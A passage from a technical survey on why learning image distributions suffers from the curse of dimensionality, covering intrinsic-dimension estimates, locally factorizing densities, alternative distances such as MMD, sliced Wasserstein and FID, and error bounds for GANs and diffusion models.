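| Test data | True k | Diffusion model | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sphere in 100 dimensions | 10 | 11 | 9.5–9.6 |
| Sphere in 100 dimensions | 50 | 51 | 34–36 |
| Images of squares | 100 | 100 | 34–38 |
| Images of blurred spots | 100 | 98 | 35–40 |

On MNIST the method gives a dimension of 66 for the digit 1 and 152 for the digit 9, with the other digits in between, while nearest-neighbour methods give 13 to 14. Stanczuk and colleagues also trained autoencoders, networks that compress each picture to a short list of numbers and reconstruct it. The reconstruction error was still falling steeply at 14 numbers and began to level off around 152. This check can overstate k, since some sets need more than k numbers for reconstruction. A circle, for example, has dimension 1, but no continuous code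 with a single number can reconstruct all of it.

### Why the methods disagree

Estimating k by counting neighbours requires them to be close enough that the set looks flat and the density looks constant between them. With n samples from a k-dimensional set, the nearest neighbour is at a distance of about n^(-1/k) times the size of the set. For 10,000 samples, this fraction is 0.40 at k = 10 and 0.91 at k = 100. At k = 100 the neighbourhood covers most of the set, and the estimate comes out too low. The curse of dimensionality therefore affects the measurement of k as well. The diffusion model partly avoids this problem because its network fills in the space between samples, so its estimate also depends on how well the network does this.

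The methods also measure dimension at different scales. Neighbour counting measures it at the distance between training images, and the diffusion method at the smallest noise level in training, which for MNIST had a standard deviation of 0.009 per pixel. Slight variations in the grey edge of a pen stroke may add dimensions at this noise scale without affecting which digits are neighbours. Font-Quer Roset, Mohan and Scaife (2025), in *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Radio Galaxy Zoo using Diffusion Models*, found the same gap for images of radio galaxies. Neighbour counting gave averages of 8 to 40, and the diffusion method gave much larger values. They suggest that noise in radio data accounts for some of the dimension.

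The diffusion estimates change with the noise level. *A Connection Between Score Matching and Local Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) compares two such estimators on 500 images, using the image generator Stable Diffusion 2. Their estimates rank the images similarly but differ in size at low noise, and one estimator returns negative dimensions at high noise. Part of the gap on MNIST arises because Stanczuk and colleagues report the highest value they find for each digit, while Pope and colleagues report an average over all images.

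The coarse scale matters most for the error at realistic sample sizes. The m-th nearest neighbour among n samples is about as far away as the nearest neighbour among n/m samples, so the neighbour estimate measures how fast the gaps between images shrink as n grows, near the current n. The estimate can be far below the true k and still be the right exponent for predicting the effect of a small increase in n. But halving the gaps takes a much larger increase, and if the dimension rises at finer scales, as the diffusion estimates suggest, the low estimate gives too optimistic a forecast.

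### What low dimension buys

If the error is a constant times n^(-1/k), halving it requires 2^k times as many images. The table also shows n^(-1/k), the ratio of the error with n images to the error with one image.

| k | Where the estimate comes from | Factor on n to halve the error | n^(-1/k), a million images | n^(-1/k), a billion images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | MNIST, neighbours | 8,192 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
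| 26 | ImageNet, lowest | 67 million | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| 43 | ImageNet, highest | 9 trillion | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| 66 | Digit 1, diffusion model | 7 × 10^19 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| 152 | Digit 9, diffusion model | 6 × 10^45 | 0.91 | 0.87 |

Without any assumption, halving the error on ImageNet would take 2^150,528 times as many images, a factor with more than 45,000 digits, so low dimension reduces the curse enormously. It still does not explain how a model could learn the distribution of photographs from millions of images, because even at k = 26, halving the error achieved with a million images would take 67 trillion.

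The uniform distribution on a k-dimensional cube, the simplest example, has no constant favourable enough to make the error small with few samples. The volume count from Fournier's setting shows that bringing its empirical distribution within a tenth of the diameter takes at least about 6 × 10^17 samples at k = 26 and 4 × 10^29 at k = 43. Photographs are not uniform on a cube, and if most of them are concentrated in a small part of their set, fewer samples would be enough.

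Smoothness on the manifold could help more than it does on the cube. The exponent reaches 1/4 when the density has smoothness s = (k − 4)/2, which is 11 at k = 26 and 19.5 at k = 43. For 32 by 32 colour images, the required smoothness is 1,534 if the data are not assumed to lie near a low-dimensional set. The theorem of Tang and Yang then requires a manifold with at least 12 or 20.5 derivatives, respectively, for the two values of k. Sets of pictures with sharp edges are unlikely to be that smooth, since the pictures of the sliding square form a curve that has no first derivative until the shifts become smaller than a pixel.

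## Data whose parts depend on each other only locally

A distribution that fills all d dimensions can still be easy to estimate if it consists of low-dimensional pieces. An estimator can learn each piece separately and combine them in ways that appear in no training sample. The simplest case is a distribution whose coordinates are independent.

### Independent coordinates

Under the uniform distribution on the cube [0,1]^d, which the empirical distribution estimates so badly, the d coordinates are independent and each is uniform on [0,1]. Suppose an estimator assumes that the coordinates are independent, but not that they are uniform. It estimates the distribution of each coordinate by the empirical distribution of that coordinate's n sample values, and returns the product of the d estimates.

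For a single coordinate, let F_n(x) be the share of the n values that are at most x. On a line, the cheapest plan keeps the mass in order, so the i-th smallest value supplies the i-th of n equal slices of [0,1]. The squared cost of this plan is the average squared horizontal gap between the graph of F_n and the diagonal. By symmetry, the vertical gap gives the same average:

W_2² = ∫₀¹ (F_n(x) − x)² dx

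The share F_n(x) has mean x and variance x(1 − x)/n, so the expected squared error is the integral of that variance, which is exactly 1/(6n).

Squared W_2 distances between product distributions add up over the coordinates, so the expected squared error of the whole estimate is d/(6n). Relative to the cube's diameter √d, the error is about 1/√(6n) for any d. With d = 3,072 and n = 50,000, the error is about 0.10, or 0.18% of the diameter. The same bound holds for W_1, which is never larger than W_2.

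The empirical distribution of the same 50,000 images is a far worse estimate. Two random points of this cube are typically 22.6 apart, and almost every point is more than 21 from even the nearest of the 50,000 samples. The W_1 error of the empirical distribution is therefore at least about 21, or 38% of the diameter. An estimator that always returned the uniformly grey image would have an error of only 16.

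The product estimate does better because it recombines the training images. To draw an image from it, we take the first brightness value from one randomly chosen training image, the second from another, and so on. It can produce about 10^14,435 different images, so the lower bound for distributions on n points does not apply.

The minimax lower bound still holds, because the hard distributions in its proof do not have independent coordinates. In a list of a trillion random corners, each value is at its maximum in about half of the images. The product estimate would therefore be close to uniform over all 2^3072 corners, and a typical corner is more than 36 away from every image on the list. The grey image is only 27.7 from every corner, so it would again be a better guess than the product estimate.

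The same argument works for independent blocks of k coordinates, and the relative error for the whole distribution equals that for one block. Without smoothness assumptions, this error is of order n^(-1/k) in W_2 for k ≥ 5. With blocks of nine pixels and 50,000 images, n^(-1/9) is 0.30, so even small blocks take many samples to learn.

### Densities that factor over small groups

Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are strongly dependent, so images sampled from a product of single-pixel distributions would look like static. A weaker assumption than full independence is that each pixel is independent of distant pixels once we know the pixels around it. A distribution with this property is a Markov random field. Its graph has one node per coordinate and links each coordinate to its neighbours.

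Take three pixels x, y and z in a row, where x and z are independent given y. Then

p(x, y, z) = p(x, y) · p(y, z) / p(y)

and two-dimensional distributions determine the three-dimensional one. An estimator can join the left part of one picture to the right part of another if they agree on y.

The Hammersley–Clifford theorem extends this to any graph. If the density is positive everywhere, it is a product of functions that each depend only on a group of coordinates that are all neighbours of each other. The largest group has size r. In a greyscale picture, r is 2 if only horizontally and vertically adjacent pixels are neighbours, and 4 if diagonally adjacent pixels are too.

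Most theorems about such densities bound the error in total variation, or in L¹ distance, which is twice as large. On the cube, W_1 is at most the diameter times the total variation, so these theorems also give upper bounds on W_1.

Vandermeulen, Tai and Aragam (2024), in *Breaking the curse of dimensionality in structured density estimation*, measure the complexity of a graph by its resilience q. In each round, we remove one node from every connected piece of the graph, and q is the smallest number of rounds that removes everything. Three pixels in a row take two rounds, the middle one first and then both ends. Independent coordinates take one, and a square grid of d pixels takes a number of order √d. For densities with bounded slope L, an L¹ error of ε takes about

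q · d^(q/2+1) · L^q / ε^(q+2)

samples, up to constants and logarithms, even if the estimator does not know the graph. A 32 by 32 grid has a resilience of at least 32, so with L = 1 and ε = 0.5 the formula gives more than 10^62 samples.

A month later, *Dimension-independent rates for structured neural density estimation* (Vandermeulen, Tai and Aragam, 2024) replaced the resilience with the size r of the largest group. It assumes that the density is positive and the graph is known. Its first estimator is a product of neural networks, one for each group. A second estimator attains the best possible rate but is too slow to run.

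Two papers show that diffusion models can reach this best rate in total variation even when the groups are unknown. *Nonparametric Estimation of a Factorizable Density using Diffusion Models* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) proves this for a specially designed network with shared weights. *Optimal estimation of a factorizable density using diffusion models* (Fan, Gu and Li, 2025) proves it for ordinary fully connected networks and also bounds the error in W_1. The table leaves out logarithmic factors. Its last column gives the factor by which n must grow to halve the error for a greyscale image of 32 by 32 pixels, with smoothness s = 1 and r = 9.

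| Result | Error measure | Rate | Factor on n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of networks (s = 1 only) | L¹ | n^(-1/(r+4)) | 8,192 |
| Diffusion model | total variation | n^(-s/(r+2s)) | 2,048 |
| Diffusion model, training adapted to W_1 | W_1 | n^(-(s+r/d)/(r+2s)) | about 1,900 |
| Lower bound for every estimator | W_1 | n^(-(1+s)/(r+2s)) | 45 |

Without the factorization, the factor in W_1 would be 2^513. For images, r/d is close to zero, so the W_1 theorem adds almost nothing to the total variation theorem. Fan and colleagues leave open whether the true W_1 rate is closer to their upper or lower bound.

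The main difficulty in the diffusion proofs is that noise destroys the factorization. In the row of three pixels, a noisy copy of y no longer reveals y exactly, so the noisy x still carries information about z. Fan and colleagues write each factor as its value without noise plus the change caused by noise, then expand the product. If the factors have bounded slope and the noise level is σ, each change is of order σ, so terms with many changes are negligible at low noise. Terms with few changes depend on few coordinates, and at higher noise levels they are also very smooth. A network of moderate size can therefore approximate the sum at every noise level.

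### What the theorems assume

The rates do not depend on d, but the constants and logarithmic factors do. The bound of Kwon and colleagues contains the factor (log n)^(2d+2s+1). For the greyscale example, even if the remaining constant is 1, the bound falls below 1, the largest possible total variation, only when n exceeds about 10^123,000. A better proof might remove this factor, but the current theorem describes only how the error eventually shrinks and gives no guarantee at any realistic sample size.

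Both diffusion theorems also require the density to exceed a positive constant on the whole cube. Fan and colleagues require it to lie between 1/c and c. Colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels fill so little of the cube that c would have to be at least about 10^48, and the constants in the bound grow with c.

Gottwald, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Localized Diffusion Models*, prove a bound whose constants do not depend on the dimension. They train a diffusion model in which the network for each coordinate sees only the coordinates within a chosen radius. This amounts to training a separate small diffusion model on every neighbourhood. The KL divergence between the data, with a little noise added, and the model's output has two main parts:

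- an error from ignoring distant coordinates, which shrinks exponentially as the radius grows;
- a sampling error, which grows with the number of coordinates in a neighbourhood.

For data on a two-dimensional grid, the best radius grows only like the cube root of log n, a quantity that is 2.2 for 50,000 samples and 2.7 for a billion. Both parts of the error bound are proportional to d, and the bound also holds for the squared W_2 distance. So, as with independent coordinates, the error relative to the diameter does not grow with d.

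This theorem assumes a log-concave density, which rules out photographs. Under such a density, the pixel-by-pixel average of two pictures is at least as probable as the less probable of the two, but the average of two photographs is a double exposure, which is typically less probable than either. Gottwald and colleagues also consider mixtures of several local distributions, which can have many peaks.

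### Long-range structure in images

Vandermeulen and colleagues test whether photographs satisfy this assumption by plotting the brightness of one pixel against that of another for 100 greyscale CIFAR-10 images. Pixels a few steps apart are clearly correlated, but the correlation nearly disappears among images in which a pixel next to the first has a fixed brightness. They conclude that r = 9, which corresponds to groups of 3 by 3 pixels, is a cautious choice.

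This evidence is weak because it comes from comparing only two or three pixels at a time. In a list of a trillion random corners of a high-dimensional cube, any two coordinates also look independent, whether or not a third is fixed, yet no estimator can learn the list from a billion samples.

Photographs also have structure that spans the whole picture. The two eyes of a face usually have the same colour, but the skin between them does not indicate which colour. If a model generated the eyes independently given the skin, many of its faces would have mismatched eyes.

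One remedy is to enlarge the neighbourhoods. Vandermeulen and colleagues illustrate this by cutting a region of 102 by 102 pixels from a photograph. The missing part is hard to guess from a border one pixel wide, but a border 12 pixels wide shows enough to guess it. If pixels up to t steps apart are neighbours, counting diagonal steps, a band t pixels wide separates the two sides, and the largest group of pixels that are all neighbours of each other is a square of (t+1)² pixels. The table shows how much harder estimation becomes as t grows, at the best L¹ rate with s = 1.

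| Width t of the separating band | Largest group r | Factor on n to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 64 |
| 2 | 9 | 2,048 |
| 6 | 49 | 2 × 10^15 |
| 12 | 169 | 3 × 10^51 |

So a band wide enough for a convincing model of photographs brings the curse of dimensionality back.

However, the theorems about diffusion models allow any small groups of pixels, adjacent or not. A group can join a patch around one eye to the matching patch around the other, so left–right symmetry only doubles r.

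For properties that affect every pixel, such as the lighting or the subject, the usual approach is to describe the image at several scales. We replace each block of 2 by 2 pixels with its average and three differences. The averages form a picture of half the width, on which we can repeat the step. Doing this three times turns a greyscale picture of 32 by 32 pixels into a picture of 4 by 4 pixels and 1,008 differences. With suitable scaling, this change of coordinates preserves all distances, so W_1 stays the same. Opposite edges of the original are only three steps apart in the small picture. We can then assume that each difference depends only on nearby differences and on the nearby part of the next coarser picture. The 16 pixels of the small picture form one group, for which halving the total variation error takes 2^18, or about 260,000, times as many samples.

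This reply works for lighting, which is visible in the small picture, but not for fine details that have to match across a distance. For example, the two sleeves of a striped shirt have stripes of the same width, but the small picture does not show the stripes.

### Hierarchical composition

A hierarchy of hidden parts can represent such matches, because one hidden variable for the shirt can determine both sleeves. Alessandro Favero's doctoral thesis, *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025), describes a simple model of this kind. It is a random grammar in which a starting symbol expands into a short string of symbols, each of these expands in turn, and the last level is the data. In one version, every symbol expands into two, there are nine levels, and each level has 32 possible symbols with eight alternative expansions each. This grammar has at most 2,304 rules, but it generates about 10^461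 sequences of length 512 from a single starting symbol.

The first and last elements of a sequence depend on each other through the starting symbol, so the dependence is not local. The data are still learnable, because pairs that are alternative expansions of the same symbol occur in the same contexts. A learner can group pairs by context, replace each pair with the symbol for its group, and repeat these steps on the resulting sequence, which is half as long. Favero calculates that the number of training sequences needed at each level grows polynomially, not exponentially, with sequence length. Diffusion models trained on such data learned the rules for short stretches first, and the sample sizes they needed at each level matched the calculation.

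To test whether real images have a hierarchy, Favero partly noised ImageNet photographs, let a diffusion model restore them, and recorded which patches had changed. In the grammar model, the blocks of patches that change together are largest at one intermediate noise level, where the starting symbol becomes uncertain. In a model with long-range correlations but no hierarchy, the blocks keep growing with the noise. In the photographs, block size peaked at 60–70% of the full noising time, as the grammar model predicts. This supports some kind of hierarchy in photographs, but it does not show that their rules are as few or as easy to find as those of the grammar.

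Favero's sample sizes are also based on how often the generated sequences obey the rules, whereas the other results here measure how far the generated distribution is from the true one. A model that always produced the same valid sequence would get a perfect score on Favero's measure, although its W_1 error would be large.

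## Distances that are easier to estimate

The slow rate n^(-1/d) depends on the distance as well as on the distribution. W_1 is the largest gap between two distributions' averages over all 1-Lipschitz functions, and in high dimension there are too many of these functions for a sample to estimate every average accurately. A distance that uses fewer test functions can have the rate n^(-1/2) for every distribution, but it may also be almost zero between two very different distributions.

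### Smoother test functions

An integral probability metric is the largest difference between a function's averages under two distributions, over all functions in a chosen class. The class of 1-Lipschitz functions gives W_1, and functions with values between 0 and 1 give total variation.

Suppose the class consists of functions with r bounded derivatives. Inside a cell of side h, such a function differs from a polynomial by about h^r, so one polynomial for each cell of side ε^(1/r) describes it to precision ε. The logarithm of the number of distinguishable functions is then of order ε^(-d/r). If d is above 2r, chaining gives an error of order n^(-r/d), the precision at which this logarithm reaches n. Setting r = 1 recovers the rate for W_1. Singh and colleagues show that no estimator has a better worst-case rate, and that once r exceeds d/2 the rate is n^(-1/2) for any class of distributions.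 If the density has smoothness s, the rate is n^(-(r + s)/(d + 2s)), or n^(-1/2) if that is slower.

For colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, the n^(-1/2) rate requires test functions with smoothness r above 1,536. A distance based on such smooth functions is barely affected by fine detail. A ripple of width h and height η in the density contributes about η · h to W_1, but only about η · h^r to the smoother distance. With d = 10 and r = 6, a ripple of width 0.1 and height 0.5 contributes about 0.05 to W_1 and 0.0000005 to the smoother distance.

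A class can also be too small to define a distance. Chewi and colleagues give the example of linear functions with slope 1, for which the largest gap is the distance between the means. Coloured static and a grey image that never changes have the same mean, so this measure is zero even though they are different distributions.

### Kernels

A kernel k(x, y) is a measure of similarity between two points, for example the Gaussian kernel exp(−‖x − y‖²/(2σ²)) of width σ. The test functions are weighted sums of bumps k(·, z) centred at various points z, with a limit on their overall size. The resulting metric is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. It needs no search for the best test function, because

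MMD²(μ, ν) = average of k(x, x′) + average of k(y, y′) − 2 · average of k(x, y)

where x and x′ are independent draws from μ, and y and y′ are independent draws from ν.

If the kernel satisfies k(x, x) ≤ 1, the expected MMD between the empirical distribution and the true distribution is at most 1/√n in every dimension. This is because each k(X_i, ·) is a vector of length at most 1, and the average of n independent vectors of this kind has an expected distance of at most 1/√n from its mean, as with an average of numbers.

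With the Gaussian kernel, the MMD is zero only if the two distributions are equal, but it can be tiny when they differ. *Hilbert space embeddings and metrics on probability measures* (2009) proves this for kernel distances in general and illustrates it with a density q(x) and a rippled copy, q(x) · (1 + ½ sin(νπx)). If q is a bell curve with variance 2, ν = 3, and the Gaussian kernel has width 1, then W_1 between the two is about 0.034 and the MMD is about 5 × 10^(-9). With a billion samples, the sampling error can be as large as 3 × 10^(-5), which is enough to hide the ripple.

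The width σ matters a great deal in high dimension. If independent images are almost always more than 10σ apart, all three averages are close to zero, and so is the MMD between photographs and static. If σ is much larger than the distances between images, the MMD is roughly the distance between the means divided by σ, so static and the grey image are again hard to separate.

### Blurring the distributions or the transport plan

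The Gaussian-smoothed Wasserstein distance adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every coordinate of both distributions and then takes W_1. Its estimation error shrinks as n^(-1/2), but with a constant exponential in d. This rate appears only once n is large enough for the blurred samples to overlap. Before that, the smoothed distance behaves much like W_1, from which it differs by at most 2σ√d. The noise removes detail finer than σ, and it shrinks a ripple of wavelength σ in the density by a factor of about 400 million.

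Entropic regularization instead favours transport plans that spread mass over many destinations. It minimizes the average of ‖x − y‖² plus ε times the KL divergence between the plan and the independent coupling. Sinkhorn's algorithm solves this problem quickly. The regularized cost of moving a distribution onto itself isn't zero, so Chizat, Roussillon and colleagues (2020), in *Faster Wasserstein Distance Estimation with the Sinkhorn Divergence*, subtract half of each distribution's cost to itself.

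For a fixed ε, the sampling error of the Sinkhorn divergence is of order n^(-1/2), but known bounds contain a constant that grows like ε^(-d/2) as ε shrinks, so the curse of dimensionality returns for small ε. As ε approaches zero, the divergence approaches W_2². For very large ε, the best plan is close to the independent coupling, and the divergence approaches the squared distance between the means, which is zero for static and the grey image.

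### One direction at a time

The sliced Wasserstein distance projects both distributions onto a line, computes W_1 there, and averages over all directions. Each projected sample is one-dimensional, so the estimation error shrinks at the rate n^(-1/2). On a line, finding the optimal transport plan only requires sorting the points. In practice one averages over randomly chosen directions, and *Statistical, Robustness, and Computational Guarantees for Sliced Wasserstein Distances* (2022) shows that this average can converge faster in higher dimension.

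Averaging over directions shrinks the measured difference between two distributions, because most directions are nearly perpendicular to any given difference. If one distribution is a copy of the other shifted by a distance v, the sliced distance at d = 3,072 is only about 0.014 · v. The max-sliced distance uses the direction in which the distributions differ most, and gives v. *Sharp bounds for max-sliced Wasserstein distances* (2024) proves that the sampling error of the max-sliced distance still has bounds that do not depend on the dimension.

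Two distributions can still be far apart in W_1 and close in every one-dimensional projection. Niles-Weed and Shkrob (2026), in *Nearly sharp comparison results for sliced and max-sliced Wasserstein distances*, build such a pair from thin discs that face in many directions. The two distributions differ only in how mass is arranged across the thickness of each disc. Projecting onto a line shows this difference only for discs whose faces are almost perpendicular to the line, and there are very few of these for any line. If W_1 is ρ, the max-sliced distance can be as small as order ρ^(1+d/2), and the sliced distance, which averages over directions, can be as small as order ρ^d. For d = 10 and ρ = 0.1, these are 10^(-6) and 10^(-10), ignoring constants.

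The choice of distance can reverse the verdict on which of two estimates is better. Let the truth be uniform on the cube with d = 3,072, and compare the empirical distribution of 50,000 samples with the rule that always returns the grey image:

| Distance from the truth | 50,000 samples | Grey image |
|---|---|---|
| W_1 | at least 21 | 16 |
| Sliced W_1 | 0.0017 | 0.23 |
| MMD, Gaussian kernel of width 20 | 0.003 | 0.27 |
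| Distance between means | 0.07 | 0 |

W_1 and the distance between means favour the grey image, while the sliced distance and the MMD strongly favour the sample.

### The distance that a GAN's discriminator measures

A Wasserstein GAN is supposed to minimize W_1, which would require searching over all Lipschitz functions, but in practice it searches only over the functions its discriminator network can represent. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, call the resulting metric the neural net distance and ask which of the two distances can be estimated from a finite sample. They define training as generalizing when the distance between a sample of real data and a sample of generated data is close to the distance between the underlying distributions.

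W_1 estimated from samples can rank a generator that has memorized its training data above a perfect one. For example, points drawn from a d-dimensional Gaussian with variance 1/d in each coordinate lie about 1 from the centre and about √2 ≈ 1.41 from each other. Two independent samples are therefore at least 1.1 apart in W_1, with high probability, unless their size is exponential in d. A perfect generator has a true error of zero, but its measured error against the training data is at least 1.1. A generator that has memorized the training data has a true error above 1.1, but its measured error is near zero once it has produced enough points.

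A generator that always returns the centre of the Gaussian has a measured error of about 1, so it also scores better than the perfect generator, without memorizing anything.

The argument shows that the measured W_1 is a poor estimate of the true one, but not that training on it must fail. A generator that can produce only Gaussians of the correct spread, with an unknown centre, cannot memorize the data. Its measured error is large for every centre, but smallest near the correct one. Training fails in this way only if the generator is flexible enough to copy the data or to collapse.

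If the discriminator has N parameters, about N · log N / ε² samples are enough to measure the neural net distance to within ε. Arora and colleagues prove this by choosing a finite grid of parameter settings so fine that every discriminator behaves almost like one on the grid. The logarithm of the number of grid points is about N · log(N/ε). At each grid point, the chance that an average over n samples is off by ε falls exponentially in nε², so with enough samples the averages at all grid points are accurate at once.

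The same theorem implies that the empirical distribution of that many samples is within ε of the true distribution. Even the best discriminator of that size can then barely distinguish the true distribution from a generator that only repeats those images. For a discriminator with a million parameters and ε = 0.1, this takes about 100 million images, ignoring constants and logarithms. More real data doesn't help the discriminator, because the limit comes from its number of parameters.

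The theorem is a weak guarantee for real GANs. With a million parameters and the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, the formula gives an ε of about 4.5, although the discriminator's output only ranges from 0 to 1. The corollary shows that a GAN's training objective need not penalize a lack of diversity, but a trained GAN could still be diverse. Arora and Yi Zhang tested trained GANs later in 2017, using the birthday paradox. If a batch of b generated images contains a near duplicate about half of the time, the generator produces roughly b² distinct images. They found the lack of diversity that the theory allows. In 2021 Jan Stanczuk and three co-authors argued that Wasserstein GANs work because their discriminators fail to approximate W_1.

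### Estimating the distance itself

Estimating only the W_1 distance between a finished model and the true distribution is nearly as hard as estimating the true distribution itself. Niles-Weed and Rigollet (2019), in *Estimation of Wasserstein distances in the Spiked Transport Model*, prove that for d > 2p, no estimator based on n samples from each of two distributions can guarantee an error in W_p below order (n · log n)^(-1/d). Computing the distance between the two samples, the obvious method, is therefore optimal up to logarithmic factors.

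Unlimited samples from the model don't solve the problem. Suppose a model returns uniformly random corners of the cube with d = 3,072, and we know its distribution exactly. The real distribution is either the same or uniform on a list of 10^24 random corners. In both cases, a billion real images almost certainly contain no repeats and look like independent random corners. But W_1 is 0 in the first case and more than 34, over 60% of the cube's diameter, in the second, because almost every corner is more than 35 away from everything on the list. No test on a billion images can reliably distinguish the two cases.

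We can use samples to show that a model's Wasserstein error is large. If we fix a 1-Lipschitz function and average it over fresh real images and fresh generated ones, the gap between the two averages is a lower bound on W_1, up to a sampling error of order n^(-1/2). No comparable method gives an upper bound, so samples alone cannot in general certify that the error is small.

Large distances are easier to estimate in W_2. Manole and Niles-Weed (2021), in *Sharp Convergence Rates for Empirical Optimal Transport with Smooth Costs*, show that for d ≥ 5 the error falls to order n^(-2/d) when the two distributions are well separated. The simplest case is a distribution μ and a copy of it shifted by a vector z. Match each sample point X to a point x of μ, and then move x to x + z. The squared cost is

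‖X − x − z‖² = ‖z‖² − 2⟨z, X − x⟩ + ‖X − x‖²

The first term is the true squared distance. The second averages to an error in the mean, which is of order n^(-1/2). With the best matching, the third averages to W_2²(μ_n, μ), which is of order n^(-2/d). So the slowly shrinking error of the empirical distribution, W_2(μ_n, μ), enters only as its square.

This gain disappears for good models. Kato and Wang found the best possible rate when the true W_2 is at least δ (*Minimax rates for estimating optimal transport distances with vanishing separation*, November 2026). For d > 4 it is the smaller of n^(-1/d) and n^(-2/d)/δ, up to logarithms. Ignoring constants and logarithms, ten billion samples in 10 dimensions give an error of 0.01 if the distributions are 1 apart, but 0.1 if they are 0.1 apart or closer. We could then measure a bad model's distance from the true distribution fairly precisely,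 but could not distinguish a model at distance 0.1 from a perfect one. For W_1 the rate is n^(-1/d) at every separation.

Estimation is also easier in the spiked transport model, where the two distributions differ only within an unknown k-dimensional subspace and share the same independent component in all other directions. Niles-Weed and Rigollet estimate W_p by projecting both samples onto every k-dimensional subspace and taking the largest distance. For W_1 with k ≥ 3, and tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, the error is of order n^(-1/k) + √(d · log n / n), so it grows with d no faster than √d.

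The search over subspaces is the obstacle. Niles-Weed and Rigollet study algorithms that access the data only through averages of functions they choose, as many practical methods do. Any such algorithm needs a number of averages exponential in d, even if each is as accurate as an average taken over exponentially many samples. They conjecture that every computationally efficient estimator suffers from the curse of dimensionality, even where an estimator with unlimited computation would not.

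### The Fréchet Inception distance

Researchers who compare image generators mostly report the Fréchet Inception distance, or FID, which Martin Heusel and colleagues introduced in 2017. It passes real and generated images through Inception, a network trained to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, and records 2,048 numbers, or features, from a late layer for each image. It then computes the mean m and the covariance matrix C of the real features, and m′ and C′ for the generated ones. The score is

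FID = ‖m − m′‖² + trace( C + C′ − 2(C C′)^(1/2) )

This is W_2² between two Gaussians with those means and covariances. (Fréchet distance is another name for W_2.) With a single feature, this score is the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. Lower scores are better.

FID avoids the curse of dimensionality because it compares only a fixed set of averages. For each distribution, these are 2,048 feature means and 2,098,176 distinct covariance entries, whatever the image resolution, and the error in each shrinks as n^(-1/2). FID does not estimate the full distribution of the features, which would be hard in 2,048 dimensions.

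For the same reason, FID does not distinguish distributions whose features have equal means and covariances, even if the distributions are otherwise very different. By a theorem of Tchakaloff, some weighted list of at most 2,100,225 photographs, all from the true distribution, exactly matches the 2,100,224 averages that determine FID. A generator that returned only these photographs, with probabilities equal to their weights, would have an FID of zero. More generally, FID is never larger than W_2² between the two feature distributions, so a high score proves that the features differ, but a low score doesn't prove that they agree.

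FID also doesn't measure anything the Inception features leave out. Inception was trained to classify objects, so details that don't help with this, such as whether the lettering on a sign is legible, may hardly affect the score.

FID estimates from finite samples are biased upwards, because two samples from the same distribution have slightly different means and covariances, and every difference increases the score. If the 2,048 features were independent Gaussians with equal spread, two samples of 50,000 images from the same distribution would have an average FID of about 2% of the total feature variance. With 5,000 images each, it would be about 20%. Real features vary mostly in a few directions, which makes the bias smaller, but it still shrinks only like 1/n, where n is the number of images. Scores computed from different numbers of images are therefore not comparable.

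Using the same number of samples for every model doesn't fully solve this, because the bias depends on the model's own distribution. Mikołaj Bińkowski and colleagues showed in 2018 that FID estimates from samples can, on average, rank two models in the wrong order. They proposed the kernel Inception distance, which is the MMD² between the same Inception features that FID uses. Leaving out the terms that compare an image with itself makes its estimate unbiased at any sample size.

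The score also depends on which real images supply the comparison statistics, and researchers often use the training images. A model that reproduces exactly those images, each equally often, then scores zero, while a perfect model that draws 50,000 new images from the true distribution has a positive score.

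## What is proved about GANs, diffusion models and flow matching

The lower bounds on the W_1 error hold for every estimator, including trained networks. Since 2023, theorems about GANs, diffusion models and flow matching have shown that trained networks can reach these bounds, up to logarithmic factors, for several of the classes of distributions discussed above. But these theorems describe idealized training, and most of them need assumptions that do not hold for photographs.

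### Three ways of turning noise into pictures

GAN training adjusts the discriminator to widen the gap between its average outputs on real and generated pictures, and adjusts the generator to close that gap.

A diffusion model learns the score, the gradient of the log density of the noised data. If the noise is Gaussian with variance t in every coordinate, the score at a noisy picture x equals

(average of the clean picture, given that the noisy one is x, minus x) / t

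Suppose the data are the numbers −1 and 1, equally likely, and the noise variance t is 0.25. A noisy value of 0.5 came from 1 with probability 98%, so the average clean value is 0.96 and the score is (0.96 − 0.5)/0.25 ≈ 1.9. To learn the score, a network is trained to predict the noise in noisy pictures. The loss is the squared error, so the best prediction is the average noise given the noisy picture. Generation starts from pure noise and lowers t in small steps. A step from t to t − h adds h times the score to the picture and then adds fresh noise of variance h.

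Flow matching adds no fresh noise during generation. In its simplest form, it joins a noise vector Z to a data point X by a straight line, and the network learns the average velocity X − Z of all the lines that pass through a given point at a given time. Generation starts at a random Z and follows these velocities.

The function that minimizes the diffusion loss on n training pictures has an exact formula. It is the score of the empirical distribution plus noise, in which the "average clean picture" is a weighted average of the training pictures. Generation with this score ends at a training picture when t reaches zero. To prove an error bound, we must therefore either explain why the network's score is closer to the true one or accept the error of the empirical distribution. Both kinds of proof exist.

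### From a training loss to a Wasserstein bound

Most earlier analyses of diffusion models assumed that the network approximates the score well, and derived how close the generated distribution is to the data distribution. Oko and colleagues instead start from the n training samples. They assume the data have a density of smoothness s on a cube, bounded between 1/C and C for some constant C. The generated distribution can be wrong because the network is too small to represent the score, because n samples don't fully determine its weights, or because generation stops before all the noise is removed. The proof bounds each of these errors and then converts errors in the score into errors in the distribution.

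The bound on the network's size comes from approximating the density by a sum of N bumps, one for each cell of width N^(-1/d). For a density of smoothness s, the error is about N^(-s/d), because such a density varies little at scales finer than a cell. Each bump is a product of d one-dimensional functions, and it remains one after Gaussian noise is added, because the noise acts on each coordinate separately. A small network can therefore compute each bump at every noise level, and the whole sum takes about N weights. The gradient of this sum divided by the sum approximates the score with a mean squared error of about N^(-2s/d)/t.

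Fitting N weights to n samples adds a squared error of about N/n. The two errors balance at N = n^(d/(d+2s)), and the squared score error, summed over all noise levels, is then about n^(-2s/(d+2s)).

Generation has to stop at some positive noise variance t_0, because the score can grow without limit as the variance goes to zero. Stopping early shifts each picture by about √(d · t_0), but t_0 can be a small enough power of 1/n that the shift doesn't matter. Starting from pure noise instead of fully noised data adds an error that shrinks exponentially with the length of the noising process.

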